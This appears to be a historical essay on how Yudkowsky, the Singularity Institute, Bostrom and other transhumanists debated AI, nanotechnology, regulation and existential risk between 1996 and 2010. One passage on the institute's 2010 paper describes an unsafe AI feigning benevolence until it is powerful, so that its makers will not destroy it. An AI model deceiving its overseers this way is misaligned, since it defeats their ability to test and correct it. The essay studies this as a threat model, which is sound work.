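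Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* argued that the institute's era had really ended a few years earlier, when it became clear that the group would not expand as Foresight had. It said that by 2006 radical life extension was on the evening news and advocates were raising serious money for research. In the comments, a writer named Simon Young announced a new transhumanist society to fight people who would hand control of biotechnology to a "world state". He meant other transhumanists, above all James Hughes of the World Transhumanist Association, who wanted governments to regulate the new technologies and make them available to everyone.

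## Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, 1996 to 2010

In August 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky told the Extropian list that he doubted the Turning Point Project would have a decisive influence. Yet in a manifesto he dated 1 January of that year and revised in April 2001, he called panic about the future the greatest danger. Yudkowsky, who was 20 at the start of 2000, wrote constantly, dated most of his work and later criticized much of it in public, so his change of mind is easier to follow than anyone else's in these circles.

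### The Plan to Singularity

On the same New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000) described in *The Plan to Singularity* how a small group might bring about the Singularity within ten years. The group would build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, with each redesign making it better at the next, until it surpassed humans. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. He thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause, so the group had to build its AI first.

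Yudkowsky worked out the schedule by estimating when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by about 2010, perhaps sooner, and expected AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. The project therefore had to bring AI forward by at least ten years. He thought money and programmers could do that, whereas uploading was too far behind and much harder to speed up. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, gave 2010 as the target date when he announced the plan to the Extropian list, though in the plan itself he preferred 2005.

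Yudkowsky's plan began with programmers writing a new programming language and a free AI framework, which would first be used to help other programmers find bugs. Companies spent so much on software that he expected the savings to create an industry around the framework. That industry would then improve the framework until researchers could use it for the seed AI. He guessed that the project needed $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. He later marked much of this plan as obsolete because the Singularity Institute, founded in July 2000, intended to have a private team build the seed AI.

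Yudkowsky called his method of planning "navigation". A navigator compares the futures that each action might lead to and picks the action with the highest expected value:

V(A) = Σ P(F | A) × U(F)

Here P(F | A) is the probability of future F if people take action A, and U(F) is how good that future would be. In his example, one action has a 30 percent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 percent chance of leading to the Singularity. A more cautious action lowers these to 20 and 45 percent. He did not say which was better, and the answer depends on how good the other possible futures are. If the Singularity is worth 1, the war is worth 0 and any other future is worth v, the first action has an expected value of 0.50 + 0.20v and the cautious one 0.45 + 0.35v. The cautious action is therefore better if v is more than a third.

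Yudkowsky wrote that life as we know it ends "either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds". Much of his case for hurrying depended on this judgment. Someone who expected humanity to survive another century without inventing better minds would have had good reason to prefer caution.

No group yet opposed the project directly, and Yudkowsky hoped to keep it that way. He expected many people to react badly, some because the Singularity contradicted their moral principles and some because they had learned their reactions from *Star Trek*. He planned to adapt his message to different audiences, resist regulation, and keep the work going if a government restricted it. He thought it would be wrong to get people attached to a wonderful future and then use that attachment to convince them that it carried no risks. But he treated public opposition mostly as a practical obstacle, and he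 called the ethical question of leaving ordinary people out "somewhat moot" because they would find out eventually.

The table of contents in Yudkowsky's announcement lists the size of each section, which is a rough guide to what worried him. The section on opposition takes up 4 kilobytes, compared with 16 on patents that might block the work and 28 on what to do if nanotechnology came first. Another 36 kilobytes cover persuasion, which was partly meant to keep opposition from forming. If nanotechnology came first, he wanted survival stations in space, an AI design ready to run on the new hardware, and a record of AI research that could survive a nuclear war. He put the survival of the species ahead of any individual's, including his own.

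In the same document he wrote that "the doomsayers and slowsayers and Luddites always prove mistaken", because new jobs replace the old ones. He quoted his father, who liked to say that a modern government would have outlawed Ford's cars to protect the saddle industry. But he accepted that economies can adapt only so fast. He wanted to speed up uses of AI that would help people adjust, such as education, and avoid speeding up uses that would cause mass unemployment, without forcing anyone to stop.

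### Why he would not slow nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's manifesto *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to that end. Under its principle of Nonsuppression, Singularitarians would not try to suppress other people's technologies. Yudkowsky began his discussion of this principle by asking why he didn't try to delay nanotechnology, even though he believed it would "inevitably lead to a planetwide and very short war".

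Yudkowsky's hostility to Luddites was partly inherited. He ranked people by "shock level", a measure of how advanced a technology they could contemplate comfortably, and put Luddites at minus two. He wrote that everyone at levels one through four, which covered most people interested in the future, despised them. If the Luddites had had their way, he said, penicillin would still be in trials and people would still live in caves. But he recognized that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument", and went on to give four.

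Yudkowsky took his first argument from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do it. For every person who thinks that AI will save the world and nanotechnology will destroy it, there is probably someone who thinks the reverse. If they sabotage each other, both projects suffer, and less farsighted organizations take over. This is good advice for allies who disagree about priorities, but it is much less convincing to someone who really expects nanotechnology to destroy the world. That person gains little from a truce that lets nanotechnology go ahead unless AI is likely to arrive first, and Yudkowsky himself estimated that AI was ten years behind.

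He then made the race argument, adding that if the democracies had refused to develop nuclear weapons, they might have handed victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin. He favored stopping such weapons from spreading but thought it suicidal to stop developing them. The argument fits poorly with his other beliefs. Drexler wanted the democracies to lead because he thought the leader could build a shield. Yudkowsky thought the shields would fail and expected a war anyway, so a Western lead was of limited use to him. He needed more time for AI, and a Western ban might have provided some. If the countries that ignored the ban were five years behind the West, it might delay the first nanoweapons by about five years, half the time he needed.

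His case therefore depends mostly on his argument that regulation would spread. He compared lobbying against nanotechnology to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. He argued that anyone in Congress who looked into nanotechnology would soon learn about AI, and that a narrow safety law would grow into a comprehensive one. In making this argument, he called "future panic" the "single greatest danger". Some evidence supported him, since both Joy and the Turning Point Project attacked several technologies together. But the recombinant DNA rules that Foresight had taken as its model had never spread to computers. The larger problem is that he counted the regulation of AI as a harm. If AI could also kill everyone, a nanotechnology law that spread to AI might be a good thing.

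His last argument appealed to humility: people have evolved emotions and limited understanding, so they cannot trust themselves to decide which technologies to suppress. Doing so would be "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". AI might even need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide, which was a real concern for his own project. On 15 March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote to someone who was trying to prevent a nanotechnological war, calling the task hopeless in the long run. He asked for nanocomputers as soon as possible, since his AI would need at least 10¹⁷ operations per second, and for at least a couple of years of peace after their invention. Humility is also a reason not to build a superhuman mind as fast as possible, but he did not apply it there.

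Under an exception to the principle, any organization that deliberately moved against a Singularitarian's technology was "fair game for direct opposition". A Singularitarian could therefore leave nanotechnologists alone and still fight the people who wanted to ban AI.

Yudkowsky called nanotechnology the most likely killer and panic the greatest danger. These claims are consistent if AI is the only escape, because anything that slows AI then leaves people exposed to nanotechnology. He feared skeptics largely because he feared nanotechnology. But calling panic the greatest danger was probably also partly rhetorical. In the *Plan* he considered a complete and enforceable ban on AI research unlikely in the United States, and he was not very worried about the Turning Point Project that August.

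He also argued in the *Principles* that delay would not change humanity's basic options, since somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people would die of old age in the meantime. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. Max More developed this argument at greater length in May 2000, though Yudkowsky's revisions make it hard to tell who wrote first. The argument's weak point is the claim that delay changes nothing, because delay would matter a great deal if people used the time to learn how to build a superintelligence that would not kill them.

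At this stage Yudkowsky wrote that even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, creating one "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share". His reason was that dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

### Friendly AI

The *Principles* contain text from different periods. In one passage Yudkowsky looks forward to the creation of the Singularity Institute, so he must have written it before July 2000. In another, apparently later, he recalls being sure that a superintelligent mind would also be supremely ethical, in ways that people would recognize as kindness and love. He still thought the claim about ethics was "probably true", but he marked the one about kindness and love "unknown". He added that with the invention of Friendly AI, "things have gotten a bit more complicated".

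Yudkowsky mentioned Friendly AI in two other places, suggesting that such a mind might respect every individual's choices and that it should be at least as good at philosophy as people are. But he did not mention it in Nonsuppression, and he argued that delay was pointless directly after admitting his doubts. He had started to question whether a superhuman AI would be kind but had not yet reconsidered whether to hurry.

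On 15 June 2001, the day Extro-5 opened, Yudkowsky (2001) presented the idea at nearly book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. A Friendly AI would benefit people without harming them, and would keep doing so however much it improved. He ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method would fail once the AI outgrew them. As a precaution, he also assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force. Safety therefore had to come from the AI's goals, and more than half the text is about how to design them.

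In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematical problem. A skeptic might say that the AI would turn the whole solar system into computers and kill everyone in the process. Yudkowsky answered that everybody who hears this story knows the result is unfriendly. People use complicated mental machinery to make that judgment, and an AI that fully understood the machinery might not need a crude rule to keep it safe. But an AI could know exactly what people would call unfriendly and do it anyway, so it would also have to care about that judgment.

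By now Yudkowsky was explicit that AI could be catastrophic in its own right. Failure could have "arbitrarily large" negative consequences, and "the future of humanity" was at stake. But his policy advice had not changed much, and he still expected better AI design to do more good than restrictions. The policy chapter takes up about a dozen of the work's roughly 280 pages, and its headings mark regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus. Drexler praised the work for filling in one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future.

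Yudkowsky continued the discussion on SL4, a mailing list named after the highest of his shock levels. He argued that solving Friendly AI would probably solve the problem of nanotechnology too, while solving nanotechnology would probably make the AI problem much worse. He said his preference for AI first did not depend on which technology was more dangerous. He presumably expected nanotechnology to worsen the AI problem by providing cheap, enormously powerful computers, which would let people build an AI by brute force without understanding it. In March 2000 he had asked for such computers and had been ready to try brute force himself.

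### The nanotechnology debate, remembered and recorded

In *Raised in Technophilia*, one of a series of essays about his own intellectual mistakes, Yudkowsky (2008) traced his hostility to regulation to his childhood. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He grew up thinking that scientists and engineers were the good guys, and that their opponents were the heirs of people who had resisted smallpox vaccination and steam engines. When someone remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, he assumed that the speaker either wanted easy applause or was covertly trying to regulate the technology out of existence.

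Yudkowsky dated his first doubts about this outlook to a debate in "1997 or 1998" over whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnological weapons. Some of his fellow technophiles thought defense would be easy and talked about unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had been ahead of defenders since 1945. By the end of the debate, he recalled, he had noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth was at risk, not only individual lives.

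Yudkowsky kept to his plans and decided to go "full steam ahead on AI", to develop it before nanotechnology. This was what he had intended all along, "but now, with a different reason". He thought he had been too attached to the benefits he expected from technology, and that his mind had found reasons to keep its old conclusions.

The Extropian archive supports this memoir on the main point. On 28 November 1996 Yudkowsky sent the list a letter he had written to a nanotechnology enthusiast whom *Fortune* had interviewed. He explained that computers double in power every 18 months. Once computers do the research, each doubling takes 18 months of *their* time, so as they get faster the doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on. These add up to three years, after which computing power "goes to infinity". He put the computers of the day at 10¹² operations per second and the human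 brain at 10¹⁷. The gap is about 17 doublings, or 25 years, so he expected the Singularity around 2025. He admitted that the arguments were "totally implausible" as stated, because they were too optimistic in some ways and too pessimistic in others. He didn't mention any danger, but this is only modest evidence that he had not thought of any, because a letter meant to recruit somebody might leave dangers out anyway.

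By late 1998 Yudkowsky was giving the reason he later described in the essay. In a message that Billy Brown quoted, he said he wanted AI "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". He wrote that he could not even try to slow them down, because that would put nanotechnology in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of the company Zyvex. Brown was unconvinced, arguing that even a specialized assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead. He also distrusted any single being with unlimited power, and preferred a Singularity involving a large community of near-equals who could restrain one another.

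The archive also includes Yudkowsky's argument about defense, from 5 January 1999. He called active shields "a pipe dream" because they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but weapons would defeat them "every single time". Relying on Gubrud's paper, which he considered the only halfway sane analysis, he concluded that deterrence would fail. He saw humanity's main hope as "a quick kill via AI". If a nuclear war set civilization back, he expected the survivors' technophobia to fall harder on the harmless technologies for enhancing intelligence than on nanotechnology, though he called this "stupid".

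Four days later, Yudkowsky recalled an earlier debate on "red goo vs. blue goo", meaning nanotechnological weapons against nanotechnological defenses. He had pointed out that nobody had proposed a shield that could withstand nuclear weapons, and someone had answered, "That's not fair." This closely matches the argument in the essay. The post also relies on his memory, but he wrote it much closer to the event, and the dates are consistent with 1997 or 1998. The only evidence that the debate first made him think about extinction is his own account ten years later.

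Yudkowsky left some of the other side's arguments out of the essay. Forrest Bishop replied that one defense was bulk, since all the world's nuclear weapons "would barely make a dent in Mt. Everest". Bulk might protect people in a deep enough shelter, but not anyone outside. Later that month another member tried to prove that nanotechnological attacks would be weaker than modern weapons. Yudkowsky answered that the attackers could use nanotechnology to build fusion bombs without much uranium, then use the bombs against the shield. On the narrow question of whether a shield could stop a nuclear attack, he seems to have had the stronger argument.

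Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying soon changed again. In late 1998 he had predicted that "grey goo will get us" if nuclear war didn't. On 27 November 1999, he told the list that he was not worried about gray goo, because any half-sane designer could avoid it. He had been reading about the two world wars and had grown increasingly convinced that countries would develop and use nanotechnological weapons. This fear was better supported than the fear of accidental gray goo. But his plan stayed the same, which fits his later suspicion that he was finding reasons for a conclusion he already held.

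Yudkowsky's posts also show that he had considered hostile AI and decided to go ahead anyway. In March 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for AI and expected nanotechnological war before 2015. A member who posted as den Otter considered any superhuman mind other than his own an unacceptable threat. He replied that a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could become such a mind himself. Yudkowsky pointed out that if everyone reasoned this way, they would all sabotage one another, and each would have a one-in-six-billion chance of winning. He concluded that people should create a superhuman AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

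That conclusion holds if people have almost no chance of surviving without AI, as he believed, and if the AI's odds of being benevolent do not depend on how long people take to build it. Suppose an AI built in a hurry has a 20 percent chance of being benevolent, and one built carefully ten years later has a 50 percent chance. Waiting is then better if people have more than a 40 percent chance of surviving those ten years. Once he accepted that designers had to work to make an AI benevolent, he could no longer recommend speed regardless of the odds.

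Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had fully realized his mistake only later, after "a stronger boot to the head". He called the critics of technology "standard human beings", not evil mutants, but he still thought his childhood view of what was wrong with them had been mostly right. As evidence he cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year and caused at least 20,000 to 120,000. A reader later objected that the estimate left out the quack medicines that nobody brings to market because they would never win approval. Whatever the right figures are, regulators can withdraw a bad drug after it has hurt some people, so the record of drug regulation is weak evidence about a technology that could kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky was still far from calling for a halt to AI, as he later did.

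### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

By 2010 the institute treated Joy's worry as reasonable but his remedy as impractical. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) cited his proposal to restrict dangerous technologies worldwide. They replied that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a treaty "difficult to enforce". They preferred to work on Friendly AI, but they also wanted research on international cooperation, to avoid an arms race that the developer most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. Yudkowsky had wanted to win a race in the *Plan*, but he and his colleagues now counted racing among the dangers. Shulman (2011) then discussed whether people might choose to restrict or slow AI, and how the hope of military advantage might lead states to continue even very dangerous research.

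The institute's warnings made some technophiles uneasy. One complained online that the warnings were a new and especially lethal kind of Luddism because they appealed to people who had been technophiles. A defender answered that the only progress the institute opposed was work on general AI that ignored Friendliness.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, made a more detailed objection. In 2001 he had called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in many years, and he later served as the institute's director of research. In October 2010 he published an essay on his blog called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The scary idea was that anyone who built advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AI could be dangerous, but he said that nobody at the institute had written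 out a rigorous argument that disaster was so likely. He therefore reconstructed one:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI that shared them only roughly would probably drift away from them.
3. Once an AI reached a certain level, it could well improve itself too fast for people to stop it.
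4. Unless its designers had proved it safe, such an AI would probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel replied that nobody would pick a mind at random, since programmers would design the AI and teach it among people. He doubted that human values were so fragile. He thought a sudden leap in intelligence was possible, but unlikely to start from an AI with the abilities of a young child. Researchers could therefore build early systems, study how they behaved and use the results to develop a theory of safety. He added that anyone who fully accepted the scary idea should stop building general AI and publishing on how to do it. That would be a private form of relinquishment, though with the aim of building a safe AI later.

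The institute's 2010 paper answers several of these points, though it does not mention Goertzel's objections. Yudkowsky and his colleagues claimed less than Goertzel attributed to them. They wrote that a broad range of designs "could cause human extinction", but declined to predict whether things would go well or badly. They argued that an AI with almost any goal would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, so it could destroy people out of indifference. This argument did not rely on minds being chosen at random.

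They also gave a reason to doubt that experiments on early systems would be enough. An unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because otherwise its makers would destroy it and it could not pursue its goals. Goertzel's researchers could then study a series of well-behaved systems and wrongly conclude that they were safe. This would be a serious problem only if a system could learn to deceive people before they learned to detect the deception, and in 2010 no system existed on which either side could test this. Goertzel was right that the institute had not shown how likely a disaster was. Hal Finney had made much the same complaint about Joy ten years earlier.

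## The transhumanist declarations and Bostrom's existential risk, 1998 to 2009

Finney and Goertzel both complained that people who warned of catastrophe had not shown how likely it was. Nick Bostrom gave a figure in 2002. His subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to assign less than a 25 percent chance to a disaster that ended humanity or permanently crippled it. Bostrom also helped draft the Transhumanist Declaration, the movement's official statement of belief. Its supporters revised it at least twice between 1998 and 2009, removing the complaint about technophobes and making it an urgent priority to reduce the risk of extinction.

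### Three wordings

Work on *The Transhumanist Declaration* began in 1998, the year Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. A mixed group of 22 people wrote it (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Tom Morrow were leading Extropians, Pearce was a utilitarian, and den Otter was the list member who regarded any superhuman mind but his own as a threat.

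The association later renamed itself Humanity+, and its page carries the text that the board adopted in March 2009. Older wordings survive in papers. In March 2002, the sociologist James Hughes reprinted the earliest one and dated it to 1998, but he also wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) that the first drafts came out in 1999. An appendix to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) contains a slightly different version, dated 2002 in the paper's reference list.

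| Subject | 1998 | 2002 | March 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technophobia | Clause 5: it would be tragic to lose the benefits through "ill-motivated technophobia". | Clause 5: the same, without "ill-motivated". | No mention. |
| Bans | Clause 3: openness to technology works better than bans. Clause 5: "unnecessary prohibitions" would be tragic. | The same. | No mention. |
| Extinction | Clause 5, after technophobia: extinction through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies would also be tragic. | The same. | Clause 3: people could lose most or all of what they value. Clause 5: reducing existential risks is an urgent priority and needs heavy funding. |
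| Research and debate | Clause 2: study the long-term consequences. Clause 6: create forums and a social order that can carry out responsible decisions. | The same. | Clause 4: both of these, plus careful thought about how to reduce risks and speed up benefits. |
| Personal choice | Clause 4: a moral right to extend one's capacities. | Clause 4: the same, now including reproductive capacities. | Clause 8: wide personal choice. |
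| Whose interests count | Clause 7: all sentient beings, including possible extraterrestrials. | Clause 7: posthumans replace extraterrestrials in the list. | Clause 6: future generations. Clause 7: all sentient beings. |

The drafters wrote about extinction from the start. They put it in the same clause as technophobia and called both outcomes tragic, but they mentioned technophobia first and had already argued against bans two clauses earlier. The 2002 revision changed little. It dropped "ill-motivated" before "technophobia", which may not have softened the text. If the drafters had meant "poorly justified", the original phrase left room for well-justified fears, and the revision removed that allowance.

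Bostrom raised the same two concerns in his own writing from the same year. In *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998), he made fun of "well-meaning biofundamentalists" and "so-called ethical experts", and recommended transhumanism as an alternative to their "ban-the-new approach". He also listed the extinction of intelligent life among the possibilities ahead, and wrote that the risks were as enormous as the benefits. He lightly revised the essay in 2001, so some of these passages may date from then.

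The board made the larger change in 2009, when it removed both complaints about opponents, moved the dangers up to the third clause, and added a warning that "not all change is progress". It did not endorse bans, but it stopped arguing with people who wanted them. It wanted beneficial uses to arrive sooner and individuals to choose their own enhancements.

### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they threaten (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable danger, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

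Bostrom complained that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks. He thought these risks needed separate treatment because people normally learn to handle danger by trial and error, and nobody can learn from an error that ends everything. He also thought nobody had much incentive to pay for protection that would benefit all countries and all future generations.

Bostrom borrowed names for his four classes partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

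- In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through accident or attack.
- In a *crunch*, people survive but can never develop into "posthumanity", a society of beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives.
- In a *shriek*, some kind of posthumanity arrives, but it realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. One uploaded mind might improve itself until it ruled everyone else, for example.
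- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization slowly and irreversibly loses the things people value, perhaps because competition rewards beings that do nothing except reproduce.

Bostrom ranked eleven bangs roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, an engineered pathogen fifth, accidental gray goo sixth, and asteroids tenth.

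Bostrom placed the opponents of technology among the crunches. He imagined a "fundamentalist religious or ecological movement" that came to dominate the world and used surveillance or mind control to make its rule permanent. But he thought a crunch much less likely than a bang, and wrote that it should not dominate people's thinking. This is about the clearest ranking of the two dangers that anyone in these circles published.

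### Why stagnation is on the list

The second half of the definition measures a disaster by the future it rules out, which is why a world without new technology is classed with extinction. If humanity could become something much greater and never does, then on this view it has lost nearly everything, even if billions of people go on living pleasantly. Bostrom concluded that without technology there is no chance of avoiding an existential disaster, because the lack of technology is already one.

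That is true by definition, so it cannot persuade anyone who rejects the definition. Chellis Glendinning or Jerry Mander might regard a million years of stable village life as a great success. The disagreement is sharper over "Maxipok", which Bostrom offered only as a rule of thumb. Under Maxipok, people should maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster, so permanent contented stagnation ranks no higher than extinction. *Existential Risk*, a later restatement, refers to humanity's potential for "desirable future development", which makes the value judgment plainer.

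The word "permanently" matters just as much, and it helps the case for a pause. Bostrom classed even a worldwide dark age as endurable, provided it ended, so a twenty-year moratorium would not be an existential disaster unless it became irreversible. This position is far more forgiving of delay than Max More's reply to Bill Joy, which held anyone who chose delay partly responsible for the resulting deaths.

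Bostrom was unsure about one case. If a good future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a "shriek", because nearly all of them would have died by then, and the 150,000 deaths a day would be part of an ongoing disaster. He called this a "profound" problem about values and did not try to resolve it, but he returned to it the following year.

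### An alternative to a ban

Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Some bans can work despite violations. The ozone layer can still recover if a few factories go on making chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single release of a machine that copies itself in the wild could end humanity. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He argued that defenses against nanotechnology weapons should be developed before many countries have those weapons, and that governments should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

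Drexler had wanted much the same in 1986. The idea is sensible, but it shares more of a ban's difficulties than it seems to. Somebody still has to recognize dangerous work in advance and slow it in countries that would like to continue it. In one of Bostrom's own examples, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. A policy of encouraging pest control and discouraging plagues would not have stopped them, because they were working on pest control.

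Bostrom also went much further on enforcement than Joy, who had asked for inspections and an oath. He described a world in which a laboratory has just built a general assembler, plans for destructive replicators are on the internet, and no defense exists. Countries would have to restrict and monitor the use of assemblers until defenses were ready, though he said this need not amount to a ban. If a country refused and persuasion failed, he thought the others should force it to comply, by a preemptive strike if necessary, even if it had attacked nobody. The scenario is extreme, but it shows that Bostrom no longer saw safety as a matter of individual choice.

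In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be developed early, because it could help people deal with the other risks and shorten the dangerous interval between the arrival of nanotechnological weapons and the arrival of defenses against them. He granted that superintelligence had dangers of its own, but said these were ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". Yudkowsky had made the same argument. Both versions leave out the possibility that people could use a delay to prepare.

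Bostrom had tried out an earlier version of the paper at a Foresight gathering in April 2001. In a note on the institute's weblog, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he suggested that the paper might become a Foresight white paper. In the published acknowledgments, he thanks Freitas, Gubrud and Hanson for comments, and Bill Joy for discussions.

### What a second of delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) extended the argument about the harm of delay to a far larger scale. It argued that stars are already giving off energy that could support living beings, so the longer people take to settle space, the more possible lives go unlived.

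He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It contains about 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, the energy of one star might power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and a human mind needs about 10¹⁷ or fewer:

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds

If each life lasts about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubted that people could live in computers, he repeated the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

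Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology, even though his argument up to that point seems to favor going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so whether humanity ever gets to the stars is far more important than how soon. He wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

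He did not set out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let P be the probability that humanity eventually settles space, T the number of years for which the stars remain useful, and d the delay. If value builds up evenly over time, a delay that lowers the risk by one point is worthwhile when

(P + 0.01)(T − d) > PT

which means that d must be less than 0.01T/(P + 0.01). With T at one billion years and success nearly certain, that is about 10 million years. If success is only an even bet, it is nearly 20 million. The number of lives per star cancels out, so the conclusion does not depend on the wild figures at the beginning of the paper.

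In Max More's version, where only people alive in 2000 count, a ten-year delay has to lower the risk of extinction by eight or nine percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom also counted people who do not exist yet, which makes the same delay worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. This reversed More's practical conclusion, but Bostrom kept nearly all of More's hopes. He wanted people to live far longer, settle space and perhaps live as software, and he agreed that delay has victims.

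Bostrom acknowledged that much of More's case still holds if only people alive now matter. If they have no real chance of living to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them on average, which makes it comparable to poverty or disease. If they do have some chance, he thought they would have to balance safety and speed, since they must avoid both a catastrophe and dying of old age first.

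A person can also want safety without wanting delay. The formula assumes that waiting lowers the risk by one percentage point, but waiting can also raise it. If nuclear war and other existing dangers carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point, and the extra preparation has to reduce the risk by more than that. A supporter of rapid development could therefore accept everything in *Astronomical Waste* and still argue against a pause, but could no longer treat the deaths during a delay as decisive. Later writers adopted the safety half of the argument so completely that, according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they usually apply the phrase to futures lost through extinction, and seldom to the losses from delay that Bostrom was describing.

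### Hughes: regulate, and beat the bio-Luddites

James Hughes came to the safety agenda through politics. He first presented his paper in November 2001, met Bostrom around then, and helped him reorganize the World Transhumanist Association. Some Extropians suspected a takeover by the left. In a poll in early 2002, 56 percent of respondents from the Extropian list were libertarians or anarchists. Hughes thought that with these politics they were losing the argument to better-organized opponents, whom he called "bio-Luddites". Jeremy Rifkin could make alliances with feminists, Greenpeace and the Christian right, while the Extropians had produced Pro-Act, which Hughes considered no more than a press release.

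He recommended that transhumanists stop treating regulation as the enemy. He argued that trade unions are less likely to fight automation if the government retrains their members, and neighbors are less likely to fight a power plant if an agency inspects it. Similarly, he thought "skittish publics" would accept life extension and genetic enhancement if the state made sure they were safe, effective and available to everyone. He admitted that such policies meant "slowing innovation in the short term, but facilitating it in the long term".

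This is openly strategic, but Hughes also had other reasons. He cared about equality, and he approved of the association's FAQ, which suggested that social security might pay for genetic enhancements. He was less fair to the Extropians, who he said generally dismissed any talk of catastrophe. But Max More had called runaway AI a serious danger in his reply to Joy, and had helped write the clause on extinction that Hughes praised as a departure from Extropian thinking.

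By 2005, Bostrom was conciliatory toward the critics. He called them bioconservatives, people who oppose using technology to change human nature, and listed what they had in common with transhumanists. One example concerned a proposal by three bioethicists to treat inheritable genetic modification as a "crime against humanity". Bostrom disagreed about genes, but he thought the term could apply to building a superintelligent machine without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features.

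### Verdoux: transhumanism without progress

In December 2009 the association's former journal published *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux, 2009), which conceded nearly everything the neo-Luddites had said about danger. Verdoux argued that technology had not made human life better overall. Farming had brought a decline in health that lasted, for most people, until the twentieth century. Inventions often solve problems that earlier inventions created. If engineers build police robots to hunt gray goo, they will call this progress, but people will be about as safe as they were before anyone invented gray goo.

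Verdoux also counted 23 categories in Bostrom's paper, compared with one or two before 1945. By that count, a century of technology would multiply the number of ways to end the world by at least twelve. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because four of the 23 are labeled "something unforeseen", and others, such as natural disease and hostile aliens, do not come from human technology. A longer list also does not necessarily mean a higher total risk, though Verdoux's other evidence, the estimates of Bostrom, John Leslie and the astronomer Martin Rees, does suggest that the risk has increased.

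Verdoux then defended the neo-Luddites against Ray Kurzweil, who often asked who would want to go back to the short, disease-filled lives of a few centuries ago. He answered that nobody had proposed this. Glendinning had written that neo-Luddites were not against technology, and Joy wanted to stop only particular kinds. The correction is fair, although the technologies Glendinning wanted to dismantle make up much of the modern world.

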